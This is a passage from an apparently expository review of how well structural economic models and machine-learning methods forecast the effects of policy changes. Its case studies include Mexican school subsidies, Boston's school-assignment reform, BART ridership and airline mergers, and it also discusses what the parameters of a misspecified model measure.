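Raval and colleagues attribute that value to domain knowledge, in particular the assumption that distance matters because of travel time. They also considered whether the forest's groups were too small and its estimates too noisy, but forests with larger groups did no better for the affected patients. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not report a forest that used travel times, which might have closed the gap. The second logit in the table also had no travel times, yet its weight rose just as much. They offer no explanation for that beyond noting that this model seemed less prone to overfitting.

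When a regulator is deciding whether two hospitals may merge, the affected patients are the ones who matter, and Raval and colleagues recommend using an econometric model in such cases, alone or alongside machine learning. They also note that the logit is much easier to adapt if a new hospital opens, because the analyst needs only to assume a quality for the hospital and look up the travel times. A forest would require an assumption for hundreds of patient groups in each of thousands of trees.

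### School subsidies in Mexico

In the hospital study, the set of choices changed but the terms of the remaining ones did not. Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty program, changed the terms by paying poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. The payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income and two thirds of what a working child could earn. Between 1997 and 1999, the program ran a randomized experiment in 506 villages, 320 of which received the payments.

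In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) used the experiment to test a structural model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model only on families that received no subsidy, then forecast the subsidy's effects.

This is possible because a school subsidy resembles a change in the wage a child gives up by going to school, and that wage already varies between untreated families. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2019) sets out a simple version of the argument. Let n be the family's income without the child's earnings, w the child's wage and g the subsidy. With the subsidy, the family has n + g to spend if the child attends school and n + w if the child works. An untreated family with other income of n + g and a child's wage of w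 − g faces the same choice, because it has n + g if the child attends school and (n + g) + (w − g) = n + w if the child works.

For example, a family with an income of 1,000 pesos, a child who could earn 300 and a subsidy of 200 should behave like an unsubsidized family with an income of 1,200 and a child who could earn 100. An analyst who has seen how unsubsidized families respond to different child wages can then forecast the response to a subsidy nobody has received. This works only if families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, and if child wages are unrelated to how much families value school.

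The forecasts were close for most groups of children. In villages with the subsidy, Todd and Wolpin predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 would attend school, and the actual figures were 74.4% and 76.3%. The forecasts were less accurate for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. They were too high by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to design a different payment schedule, which it predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment could not test that forecast because it included only one schedule.

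Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, repeated the exercise with five machine learning methods. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because Chen's training data did not include any subsidized households either. Chen trained the methods on the untreated villages in 1997 and 1998 and the treated villages in 1997, before payments began, then tested them on the treated villages in 1998.

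All five methods had a lower average error than the structural model across eight groups of children. AdaBoost, which combines many simple trees, did best, with an average error of 2.15 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice for this kind of program.

One reason to doubt that conclusion is that the structural model's higher average error is due entirely to the older children who were behind in school, and its sample included only 66 such girls and 96 boys. With groups this small, chance alone would typically move the attendance rate by 5 or 6 points. Over the other six groups, the structural model's average error was 1.1 points and AdaBoost's was 2.5. The two studies also used slightly different samples, and the groups overlap, so some children count more than once.

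A more serious problem is that two of Chen's methods did not pick up any effect of the subsidy, as Chen notes. These were CART and C4.5, which each build a single decision tree. Both still had a lower average error than the structural model. CART did so partly because it overestimated attendance even without a subsidy. For girls of 12 to 15 in untreated villages in 1998, it gave 73.7% when the true figure was 67.3%. That overestimate happened to be about as large as the effect of the subsidy, so the same tree looked accurate in the treated villages.

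A better test of a policy forecast is whether it captures the change. The table uses Chen's figures to compare attendance among children of 12 to 15 in the treated villages before and after payments began, in percentage points:

| Model | Girls, predicted change | Girls, actual change | Boys, predicted change | Boys, actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | +13.1 | +11.5 | +9.1 | +6.8 |
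| Random forest | +8.9 | +4.9 | +6.2 | +3.8 |
| LASSO (a regression that drops weak inputs) | +3.7 | +4.9 | +0.3 | +3.8 |
| AdaBoost | +2.5 | +4.9 | −0.2 | +3.8 |
| C4.5 | +2.2 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +3.8 |
| CART | +1.9 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +3.8 |

The actual changes in the first row differ from those in the other rows because the samples differ. By this measure the structural model did best, missing by about 2 points on average. LASSO was nearly as close, and the forest and AdaBoost missed by about 3. For boys, four of the five machine learning methods predicted a fall or almost no change. The comparison is rough because some of the change had nothing to do with the subsidy, and because the predictions for 1997 are for children in the training data, which makes methods that fit those data closely look better than they are.

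Chen's second test simulated each couple year by year from the year they married until 1997 or 1998, using only what was known at the start. For the untreated villages in 1997, the structural model's error averaged 5 percentage points and never exceeded 8. The random forest's error averaged 10 points and reached 33. C4.5 was almost as accurate as the structural model on average, with an error of just over 5 points, but its largest error was about 13.

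Chen traces the large errors to the separate models that the machine learning simulations needed for family income, pregnancies and failed school years. Each year's mistakes carried over into the next. Pregnancies were hard to predict because only about 13% of households in the training data had one, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting none. The structural model includes having a child among the decisions it explains. The simulation shows that structure can help when errors build up over many steps, but it did not involve a change in policy, so it does not test whether structure helps under new conditions.

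### Choosing whom to pay in Morocco

Gechter and colleagues tested whether the Mexican results could guide a similar program in Morocco. They imagined a planner who decides which children are eligible for payments and wants the extra schooling to be worth the cost. They used each method to recommend a group of children, then used the results of a randomized experiment in Morocco to judge how good the recommendation was.

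Two methods used the Mexican experiment. The simpler one applied the average effect for each age and sex in Mexico to Moroccan children. The more elaborate one used a type of random forest to estimate how the effect varied with many characteristics of the child and family. The other two methods were structural models fitted to data on Moroccan children who had not received payments. One was flexible and covered a single year. The other was more rigid and covered children's schooling until age 18.

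The simple averages and the rigid structural model did best, with no significant difference between them. The averages selected 13% of children for payments, while the rigid model selected almost none. The forest selected more children than the averages did, which raised enrolment by another percentage point, but the extra payments cost more than the extra schooling was worth. The flexible structural model did only slightly better than making every child eligible.

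This study gave mixed results, though Liang cites it as evidence that structural models give better recommendations in new places than black-box methods do. One structural model did well and the other badly, and a table of averages with no model of behaviour matched the better one. In this case, simplicity seems to have mattered more than structure. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the forest had picked up details of how the program worked in Mexico, and that the flexible structural model had overfitted the Moroccan data. They describe their results as preliminary because they had collected data for seven settings but report on only one pair of countries.

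### How the type and size of the change matter

These studies suggest that structure helps more when the training data cover less of what is being forecast. The forest did badly on unfamiliar gambles. In the hospital study, machine learning's lead over the logit shrank among patients who were likely to have lost their first choice, though it disappeared only in the hardest-hit groups at Sumter. In both cases the training data contained few or no comparable observations, and the domain model supplied a rule that linked the new situation to the old one. The domain model did not help when the questions stayed the same but the people changed.

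The quality of the domain model also matters. Within a single pool, prospect theory was almost as accurate as the forest, so it needed only a small advantage in new conditions to overtake it. The hospital logit had a much larger gap to close. In Liang's survey, economic models predict the value of simple gambles and the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma almost as well as machine learning does, but they are far worse at predicting people's first moves in a new game or how they value gambles with unknown probabilities. A structural model of such behaviour would need a large advantage in new conditions to be worth using, and Liang says researchers need more evidence on how widely the advantage extends.

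An overseer therefore cannot easily interpret a report that a system is accurate "after a change in conditions" without knowing which cases the report covers. A high average can come mostly from people the change did not affect, as with the hospitals, or from errors that happen to cancel, as with CART in Mexico. The overseer would learn more from the system's accuracy for the most affected people, and from whether it predicted the direction and size of the change.

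These studies scored the models' predictions or decisions, not their parameters. Prospect theory's success in new pools does not show that its four parameters correctly describe how people think about risk, and Todd and Wolpin's forecasts could be close even if some of their estimates of parents' preferences were wrong. Better forecasts are a reason to use a domain model, but they do not by themselves show that an overseer can rely on its parameters.

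### Stronger learners

The machine learning methods in these comparisons are old by current standards. Each learned from scratch from a single dataset, which is one reason none had a sensible way to fill gaps. Newer systems first train on a very large number of datasets and may learn useful general patterns from them.

In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tested such a system, Google's TabFM, which had been trained on artificial tables of data. The test used the choices of 1,000 American adults in 26 tasks about matters such as risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money. Aguiar hid all of a person's choices of one kind and had TabFM predict them from the person's other choices. TabFM also received 100 other people's answers to the hidden task, but its weights stayed fixed.

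TabFM's error was 17% lower than the error from predicting the typical answer for everyone. It also beat two strong tree-based methods that had the same information. When Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, the gain disappeared, so TabFM was using patterns in how individuals behave across tasks.

Aguiar then built a structural model on top of TabFM. The model takes TabFM's internal description of a person and a task, and uses one formula, with the same coefficients for every kind of choice, to calculate a utility for each possible answer. Its predictions were within two rows of the person's answer on a list of choices 66% of the time, compared with 71% for TabFM alone and 40% for the typical answer. When Aguiar estimated the coefficients without any data on the hidden kind of choice, the structural model's figure was still 63%.

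So imposing a common structure on a strong learner reduced its accuracy only slightly, and the structure also held for kinds of choices that were not used to estimate it. This is a milder test than a change of policy, because TabFM was still given other people's answers to the hidden task. Aguiar similarly argues that using the same fixed parameters in many settings addresses part of the Lucas critique, but that the system's internal descriptions would also have to stay stable when payoffs and information change, which the experiment did not test.

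An overseer would also be able to check very little in the model. Its coefficients apply to 128 random mixtures of TabFM's 2,048 internal quantities, and none of them represents something like risk aversion or impatience that the overseer could compare with other measurements.

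## When a structural forecast of a reform fails, which part fails?

A forecast of a reform combines several inputs and assumptions, any of which can be wrong. Once the reform has taken effect, an analyst can look for the faulty part by replacing one input at a time with its true value and rerunning the model. If the error shrinks a lot, that input was a main cause.

Economists have rarely run even the simpler test of comparing a structural forecast with what happened. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke complained that economists who study industries kept forecasting with structural models without showing that the forecasts were accurate. "Proponents of this work seem to favor it as a matter of principle," they wrote. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied with a few cases in which economists had checked merger forecasts. They also stressed comparing a model with an alternative,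 since a poor forecast may still be the best one available. Pathak and Shi (2018) recount this exchange in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* and respond to both sides. They published forecasts of a Boston school reform before it happened, then compared them with the outcome and with a simple rule of thumb.

### Boston's school reform

Families in Boston rank the public schools they want, and an algorithm assigns places using the rankings, a lottery and priorities for certain children, such as those with a sibling at the school. Families gain nothing by ranking schools dishonestly, so the rankings are good evidence of what they prefer. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families chose mostly among the 25 to 30 elementary schools in their own zone. The city wanted children to attend schools closer to home and asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans.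 It chose a plan that gives each address its own list of every school within a mile, the nearest schools in the better quality tiers and a few others.

There are two kindergarten grades, K1 and K2, and schooling becomes mandatory in K2. The new plan removed sixteen schools from a typical K1 applicant's options, added three and kept nine. The change was smaller for the schools families wanted most. In 2014, 93% of K1 applicants' first choices were schools they could also have chosen under the old plan. So the forecasters mainly had to predict how families would choose from a shorter list of familiar schools.

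In *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, Pathak and Shi (2014) published their methods and forecasts in January, before families submitted their choices. Their main model was a logit in which a school program's utility depends on the school's general appeal, the walking distance, and whether the child already attends the school, has a sibling there, lives within a mile of it or needs its language program. The weights on distance, test scores and racial makeup vary with the child's race and neighbourhood income. They also specified a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary randomly between families, but could not compute it in time for the reform. Its results were nearly identical, so the figures below come from the plain logit.

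The rule of thumb has no parameters to estimate. It assumes that children already at a school want to stay, and that other families put a sibling's school first. English learners then look for language programs. Next, families prefer a better quality tier and, within a tier, the closer school. The school district had used similar ideas in its own analysis.

Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for each grade in each of 14 neighbourhoods:

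- *Access to quality* is the average child's chance of getting into a top-tier school if the family ranks all such schools first.
- *Distance* is the average walk to the assigned school.
- *Unassigned* is the number of children without a place after the first round.

All three depend on who applies, which the logit does not explain, so the applicants are auxiliary inputs. Pathak and Shi projected the number of applicants from the previous four years of data, using a trend where they found a statistically significant one and an average elsewhere.

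### Replacing the applicants

The table shows the error of each forecast, combined across the 14 neighbourhoods. The last column uses a logit model that Pathak and Shi refitted to the choices families made after the reform.

| Outcome | Logit, forecast applicants | Rule of thumb, forecast applicants | Logit, true applicants | Rule of thumb, true applicants | Refitted logit, true applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
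| Access to quality, K1 (percentage points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Access to quality, K2 (percentage points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 | 13 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

In the original forecasts, the logit did better than the rule of thumb for K1 but not for K2, where the rule had lower errors for access and unassigned children. The logit was also overconfident, as its 95% prediction intervals for K2 access contained the true value in only 36% of neighbourhoods.

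This did not show up in an earlier test. Before the reform, Pathak and Shi used 2012 data to forecast 2013, when the choice lists did not change. The logit's error for K2 access was 5 points, compared with 31 for the rule of thumb, and the logit's intervals contained the true value in every neighbourhood.

With the true applicants, the logit had the lower error on all six outcomes, though only barely for unassigned children. The rule of thumb's error for K2 access rose from 13 points to 22 when it used the true applicants. Its original success came from two errors that happened to cancel, much as CART's did in the Mexican study.

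Refitting the logit to the new choices barely changed its errors and made some slightly worse, so outdated preferences were not the main problem. Some errors could grow because the refitted model's better fit to families' rankings does not guarantee better forecasts of access or distance. Pathak and Shi had also assumed that families would rank up to ten programs. Using the number they actually ranked in the refitted model lowered the access errors to 3 points in K1 and 7 in K2, but slightly raised the distance errors.

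The applicant forecasts were wrong in several ways. Pathak and Shi predicted that 1,482 children already in the district would apply to continue into K2, with a standard error of 30. The actual number was 2,051, which is 19 standard errors higher. They also predicted 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. The forecast total was only 6% off, but the mix mattered too because continuing children have first claim on places at their school. They expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify as English learners, and only 15% did.

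None of these errors was about which schools families prefer. Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the district assigns continuing children, whose program codes sometimes change when they move up a grade. The number of new applicants had been rising and then fell, either because Boston had fewer young children or because more families chose charter, private or suburban schools. The share of English learners dropped because another office in the district changed the eligibility test. A structural model that also explained the decision to apply might have helped predict the fall in new applicants, but it would not have helped with the other two errors.

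### What stayed stable

The refitting result supports the assumption that preferences stay the same when the choice list changes. The city had also started showing families each school's quality tier on a new website, which could have changed what they looked for. The rule of thumb implied that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first. Fewer than 35% did, close to what the logit predicted.

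The individual coefficients were less stable. Between 2013 and 2014, the basic weight on walking distance went from −0.403 to −0.557, a 38% increase in size. The bonus for living within a mile of a school fell from 0.399 to 0.133. The coefficient for how the appeal of test scores varies with neighbourhood income changed sign twice, from 0.42 in 2012 to −0.91 in 2013 and then to 1.76 in 2014. The first of these changes came before any reform.

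Some of these movements offset each other. For a Black or Hispanic child from an area with a median income of $50,000, the total weight on distance combines three coefficients:

- 2013: −0.403 + 0.114 − 0.5 × 0.296 ≈ −0.44
- 2014: −0.557 + 0.216 − 0.5 × 0.274 ≈ −0.48

This child's total weight grew by only 9%. An overseer would think that preferences had changed a great deal if they compared the basic distance coefficients, but hardly at all if they looked at the forecasts. Pathak and Shi claim only that any changes in preferences were too small to affect the accuracy of the forecasts. This claim is weaker than saying that each named parameter is invariant, and it is based on one year of a reform that mostly removed options.

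### Would the city have chosen differently?

A forecast with large errors can still rank the options correctly. To check this, Pathak and Shi used the refitted logit and the actual applicants to simulate eight plans, including the old one, and used the results as a reference.

In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the model with the old coefficients and the 2013 applicants put the K1 access figure at 96% for the plan that Boston chose, higher than for four of the five plans that would have divided the city into more zones. In the reference simulation, the figure was 78%, lower than for every alternative except keeping the old system. With the old coefficients and the true applicants, it was 83%, and the eight plans ranked in the same order as in the reference simulation. So the wrong ranking came from using the 2013 applicants.

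Across all neighbourhoods and outcomes, the logit with its old coefficients and the true applicants reversed 5% of the comparisons between plans. With the 2013 applicants it reversed 16%, and the rule of thumb reversed 32%. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have picked another plan given a better forecast of applicants, but that the logit was still more useful than the rule of thumb. The comparison somewhat favours the logit because the reference is itself a logit, since nobody can observe the outcomes of the plans Boston rejected.

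### An accurate forecast with wrong parts

The best-known success of this kind of model is Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s. McFadden, who developed the logit for problems like this, described the project in ACCESS Magazine (2002). His team surveyed travellers before BART was running and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while the team predicted 6.3%. The actual figure was 6.2%. BART's own initial forecast of total ridership was also too high. It forecast 258,500 riders in 1975 but carried 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

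The forecasts for other ways of getting to work were less accurate:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |

McFadden writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and therefore underestimated how much BART would depend on access by car or bus. They also expected too many people to keep taking the bus. An overseer who saw only the BART figure would have had no reason to doubt the model's walking parameter, but a planner who used it to decide how much parking a station needs could have made a serious mistake. McFadden has also said that the team was lucky, given the standard errors of its forecasts.

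The test was easier than Boston's in one respect. The team went back to the same people, so the comparison depended much less on predicting who would be travelling.

### A pension bonus

*Three Models of Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1992) reports an even cleaner test. A large American company offered its office staff a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired during 1982. The researchers fitted their models to the 1980 decisions of 993 men aged 50 or over, then predicted which of the 800 still there in 1982 would leave. They knew who the employees were and what the company was offering, so few auxiliary inputs could go wrong.

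In their "option value" model, an employee compares the value of retiring now with the value of retiring at the best later date, and leaves if waiting has nothing to offer. The parameters describe how much the employee discounts future income, how much more a dollar is worth without having to work for it, and attitudes to risk. The table shows the percentage of employees of various ages who left:

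| Age | Actual, 1981 (no bonus) | Predicted, 1982 | Actual, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 8.5 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 29.9 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 89.5 |

The model predicted a large rise in retirements and was almost exactly right at age 60, but it overpredicted departures among people in their late fifties. It did worst at 65, where it had already failed in 1980, predicting that 35% of 65-year-olds would leave when 85% did. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to a habit of retiring at 65 that has nothing to do with pay or pensions. This error comes from the domain model, and better data on the employees would not have fixed it.

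Lumsdaine and colleagues also tried simpler probit models, which predict retirement directly from quantities such as pension wealth and next year's pay. One fitted the 1980 data better than the option value model (an error score of 28 compared with 54) but did worse on the 1982 bonus (68 compared with 38), greatly overpredicting retirements. They think this is because it accounts for only the year ahead, while employees consider all their possible retirement dates. Another probit model, which included age, also fitted the 1980 data well but predicted almost no response to the bonus.

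The researchers fitted two versions of a more complex model, with different assumed distributions for the random terms. The versions predicted the effect of the bonus about equally well, but employees valued a dollar next year at 62 cents today in one and at 92 cents in the other. An overseer might find the first figure implausible and the second reasonable, but the accuracy of the forecasts gave little reason to prefer either version.

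Missing data on an input can matter more than the choice between such models. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated ending early Social Security benefits, which start at 62. In one version of the complex model, the share of 62-year-olds retiring fell from 24% to 21%. When they refitted that version without data on the company pension, which many earlier studies had also left out, the share fell from 29% to 8%. Nobody could check either forecast against a real reform, but the refitted model's estimate of Social Security's effect included some of the pension's effect.

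### Airline mergers and how firms compete

Merger forecasts need an assumption about how firms set prices, which economists call conduct. The analyst estimates how demand responds to prices, then works out what costs would make the current prices most profitable for competing firms. Finally, the analyst treats the merging firms as having one owner and calculates the new prices.

A merger forecast can depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the firms' conduct. Suppose two airlines fly a route, and each carries 150 − (its own fare) + 0.5 × (its rival's fare) passengers. Both charge $200, so each carries 50. If they compete, each airline's most profitable fare is (150 + cost)/1.5, where cost is the cost per passenger. If they set fares together, the most profitable fare is 150 + cost/2. An analyst who assumes that they compete infers a cost of $150 from the $200 fare, and predicts that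 a merger will raise the fare to 150 + 150/2 = $225, or by 12.5%. An analyst who assumes that they already coordinate infers a cost of $100 and predicts no change.

Both analysts use the same correct demand equation, and both models fit the pre-merger fares perfectly. An overseer who checked only the demand parameters would have no way to choose between the forecasts.

*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters, 2006) compared simulated and actual prices for five airline mergers from the 1980s. Standard simulations were not generally accurate, and Peters concluded that an important reason was that firms did not behave as the models assumed. An earlier version (Peters, 2003) covered six mergers and was more favourable to simulation. It attributed a large part of the price changes to the change of ownership, and most of the rest to changes in costs or conduct. New competitors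 and shifts in demand usually had little effect. The simulated prices also depended heavily on the choice of demand model, so the assumptions about demand were doubtful as well as those about conduct.

Das (2017) calculated that the change of ownership in the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways would by itself raise prices by 3%, but prices fell. The prediction improved when Das relaxed the assumption about conduct. Lower costs can also explain a fall in prices. In the example above, the first analyst could explain a fare below $200 after the merger only if the cost per passenger had dropped from $150 to less than $100. Price data alone may not show whether costs or conduct changed, so an overseer would want separate evidence on costs, such as fuel and staffing records.

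Another assumption in standard simulations is that rival airlines keep offering the same service. Li, Mazur and colleagues (2022), in *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers*, let rivals switch between nonstop and connecting flights. They also took into account that an airline without a nonstop flight on a route probably has a reason for not offering one. With both changes, their simulations matched what happened after actual mergers.

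### Varying the inputs in advance

An overseer has to decide before the true inputs are known, but can still test which inputs would change the conclusion. Pathak and Shi recommend running a forecast with a range of values for the auxiliary inputs and reporting whether the conclusion holds. In Boston, an overseer could have ranked the plans again with several hundred more continuing children, or with half as many English learners. For a merger, an overseer could repeat the simulation under different assumptions about how the firms compete.

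A forecast's range of uncertainty has to be wide enough. Pathak and Shi allowed for uncertainty about applicants, but they estimated it from only four years of data, which included nothing like the new language test. The enrolment staff they worked with did not know that the test would affect the forecast. The people most likely to know were in the Office of English Learners, which had little to do with school assignment.

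## When is a wrong model worse than no model?

Varying the inputs tests a forecast only if the domain model is roughly right. If the model is misspecified, estimation still produces parameter values, often with small standard errors, so an overseer needs to know what those values measure.

### What the parameters of a wrong model measure

Suppose the true law is y = x², and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 3 if they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, although the law is the same. In general, inputs spread evenly from a to b give a slope of a + b, so this "parameter" depends entirely on which inputs the analyst saw.

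Most analysts would find nothing alarming in the fit to the first dataset. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in y, and more data would only make the estimate of 1 more precise.

*The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) reviews what estimates converge to when a model is wrong. A least-squares slope converges to a weighted average of the local slopes. For y = x², the local slope is 2x, which averages 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 3 between x = 1 and x = 2. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable, converges to the version of the model whose distribution is closest to the true one. Both methods find the best fit for the training conditions, and a different fit may be best when conditions change.

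The slope also depends on how the analyst weights the observations. If the analyst counts every observation above 0.5 three times, the slope on the first range rises from 1 to 1.08. If the law were a straight line, this reweighting would make no difference apart from noise.

Economists often face such choices because they fit many structural models to selected features of the data, called moments, such as averages and correlations. When there are more moments than parameters, a wrong model usually cannot reproduce them all, and the analyst has to decide which matter most. The J-statistic measures how poorly the model fits the moments. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio show that when a model is only slightly wrong, the range of estimates an analyst can reach by reweighting the moments grows with the square root of J. If J is 9, the analyst can choose weights that make any given value appear to be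 rejected with a t-statistic of at least 3, well above the usual threshold of about 2. In their sample of 36 recent papers in the *American Economic Review*, 22 had more moments than parameters, but only 3 reported the J-statistic or a test based on it.

Choosing the moments gives a developer even more freedom. Andrews and Sanders show in *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* that when a model is misspecified, someone who knows the data well can usually choose moments that make any parameter value the only solution, often with little increase in the reported standard errors. An overseer who sees a plausible value should therefore ask how much it changes when the developer fits the model in other ways.

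A wrong model can be better or worse than no model, depending on the inputs. Without a model, one could make a naive forecast that always predicts 1/3, the average of y for inputs from 0 to 1. On new inputs from 1 to 2, this forecast has a typical (root mean square) error of 2.18, while the line fitted to the same data has an error of 1.16. On new inputs from −1 to 0, the line's error is again 1.16, but the naive forecast's is only 0.30. The line does worse there because it predicts that y falls as x falls, when y actually rises.

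### A refunded toll

In the commuter example, the logit predicted that a $3 toll would cut the share who drive from 62% to 27%. If employers refund the toll, driving costs commuters no more than before, so 62% still drive. The logit's prediction is then 35 points too low, while the naive forecast of no change is correct.

The logit's coefficients are correct, but the assumption that drivers pay the toll themselves is wrong, and no data from before the toll could reveal the error. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio distinguish between a model that fails to fit the data and a model that wrongly describes how the data relate to the quantity of interest. A model can fit perfectly and still be wrong in the second way, as was true of some models of airline competition before the mergers.

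The logit can be worth using even when it is not exactly right. If employers refund half of the toll, 44% of commuters drive. The logit's forecast is then 17 points too low and the naive forecast is 18 points too high. So the logit is more accurate as long as employers refund less than about half.

An overseer who doesn't know what employers will do could also forecast 45%, halfway between the two. That forecast would be off by at most 18 points, whatever share employers refund. But finding out what employers plan to do would be much more useful than any compromise.

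### Deep parameters that drift

Macroeconomists have looked for signs of misspecification in dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which they built in response to Lucas. These models derive the behaviour of a whole economy from assumptions about preferences, technology and expectations. Central banks use them to analyse policy, assuming that the "deep" parameters describing preferences and technology do not depend on policy.

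Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, give an example of how a constant preference can seem to change. In their artificial economy, people live for two periods, working when young and living off their savings when old. Everyone gives the future the same weight, β, relative to the present. An economist who does not know this fits a model with a single household that lives forever. Working from their equations, if the population grows at a steady rate, the economist's estimate of β is

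((1 − α) / α) × (β / (1 + β)) / g²

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and g is the size of each generation relative to the one before. Let β = 0.5 and α = 0.4. With a constant population, the estimate happens to be exactly right, at 0.5. If each generation is 10% larger than the last, the estimate is 0.41, and if each is 10% smaller, it is 0.62. People seem to become more patient when birth rates fall, although their preferences are the same.

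Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez then estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data. They let parameters drift and assumed that people in the economy knew about the drift and acted on it. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation became much stronger after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, a policy change that a structural model should be able to handle. But the parameters for how slowly firms and households adjust prices and wages, which were meant to be structural, also moved.

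Their model used a common assumption, due to Guillermo Calvo, that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to reset its price in any quarter. The estimates implied that prices were less rigid when inflation was higher. A likely reason is that firms choose to change prices more often when inflation quickly makes the old ones unprofitable. If so, the "fixed chance" depends on firms' decisions, like the 14 cents that households spent from each extra dollar in Lucas's example. A central bank that estimated it during a period of low inflation would underestimate how quickly prices would adjust if inflation rose.

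Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge limits to their evidence. With so few quarters of data, their estimates are imprecise. They also assumed that the typical size of economic shocks stayed the same. If shocks became larger or smaller, the change could appear in their estimates as drift in other parameters.

In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), Estrella and Fuhrer asked whether models with explicit expectations are more stable than the older kind Lucas criticized. They published a later version as *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003). For the single-equation part of the study, they fitted standard equations for inflation and output to US data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking equations used only past values, while the forward-looking ones came from theories of optimizing behaviour and included people's expectations. They looked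 for breaks in these equations around changes at the Federal Reserve in 1979, 1982 and 1987.

They concluded that some forward-looking models may be less stable than their backward-looking counterparts. The backward-looking equations also fitted much better, accounting for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output relative to its potential, while the forward-looking equations did no better than a simple average. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the measure of fit does not quite suit the method they used for the forward-looking equations.

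A model that explicitly represents people's expectations can fail if it gets those expectations wrong. In the earlier inflation example, suppose people take several years to notice the government's new policy. Until they do, the simple regression is right about unemployment, and a model that assumes they notice at once is wrong. Estrella and Fuhrer add that a backward-looking equation may have stayed stable only because past policy changes were small, so it might not stay stable after a larger one.

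Tabor argues in *Fixed Models in a Changing World* that economists make these problems worse by fitting constant parameters to long periods. The relation between unemployment and inflation has changed several times, for example as unions lost bargaining power and trade grew. An estimate that covers all of these periods may not describe any of them. Economists then try to explain the poor fit by adding features to the model, such as slower learning, even though the relation itself has changed.

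Defenders of structural models accept some of this. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez say that the possibility of drift is not enough reason to abandon constant parameters, since researchers have to simplify to make progress. Drift can also show which part of a model needs work, which in their case was price-setting. They also point out that DSGE models had a good forecasting record, even compared with the judgement of central bank staff. The industrial economist Ariel Pakes argued in 2003 that no model is exactly right, and that a model should be judged by whether it gives "a more meaningful approximation than the next best alternative".

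This is a good defence of using the forecasts, but it is less useful to an overseer who wants to check the parameters. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio note that a preference parameter tied to one particular formula may have no true value outside that formula, whereas a forecast quantity, such as the number of people who will drive, does. The patience of a household that lives forever is one of these formula-bound parameters, and an overseer has nothing to compare it with. The value of travel time is easier to check, because researchers can survey people about how they would trade minutes for dollars without assuming a logit.

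### Protecting the parameter that matters

Suppose a model predicts sales from price and other characteristics, such as brand. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024) prove in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification* that the model must be flexible enough to describe the effect of price roughly correctly. Otherwise, no choice of parameter values can guarantee good answers about price, even if the analyst knows the true process. The model can be badly wrong about the other characteristics and still give good answers about price, provided the analyst estimates the price effect from differences in price that are unrelated to those characteristics.

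For example, suppose beer sales in a neighbourhood are 10 − price + 3x², where x is −1, 0 or 1 for low, middle or high income, and each is equally common. The brewer charges 5 + x² + z, where z depends on delivery costs. The analyst wrongly assumes that income has a straight-line effect on sales. If x² and z vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the estimated effect of a $1 price increase in a regression is to *raise* sales by 0.5, when the true effect is to lower them by 1. The estimate is wrong because the price coefficient includes part of the effect of income. If the analyst uses only the price differences that come from delivery costs, the estimate is −1, which is correct despite the mistake about income.

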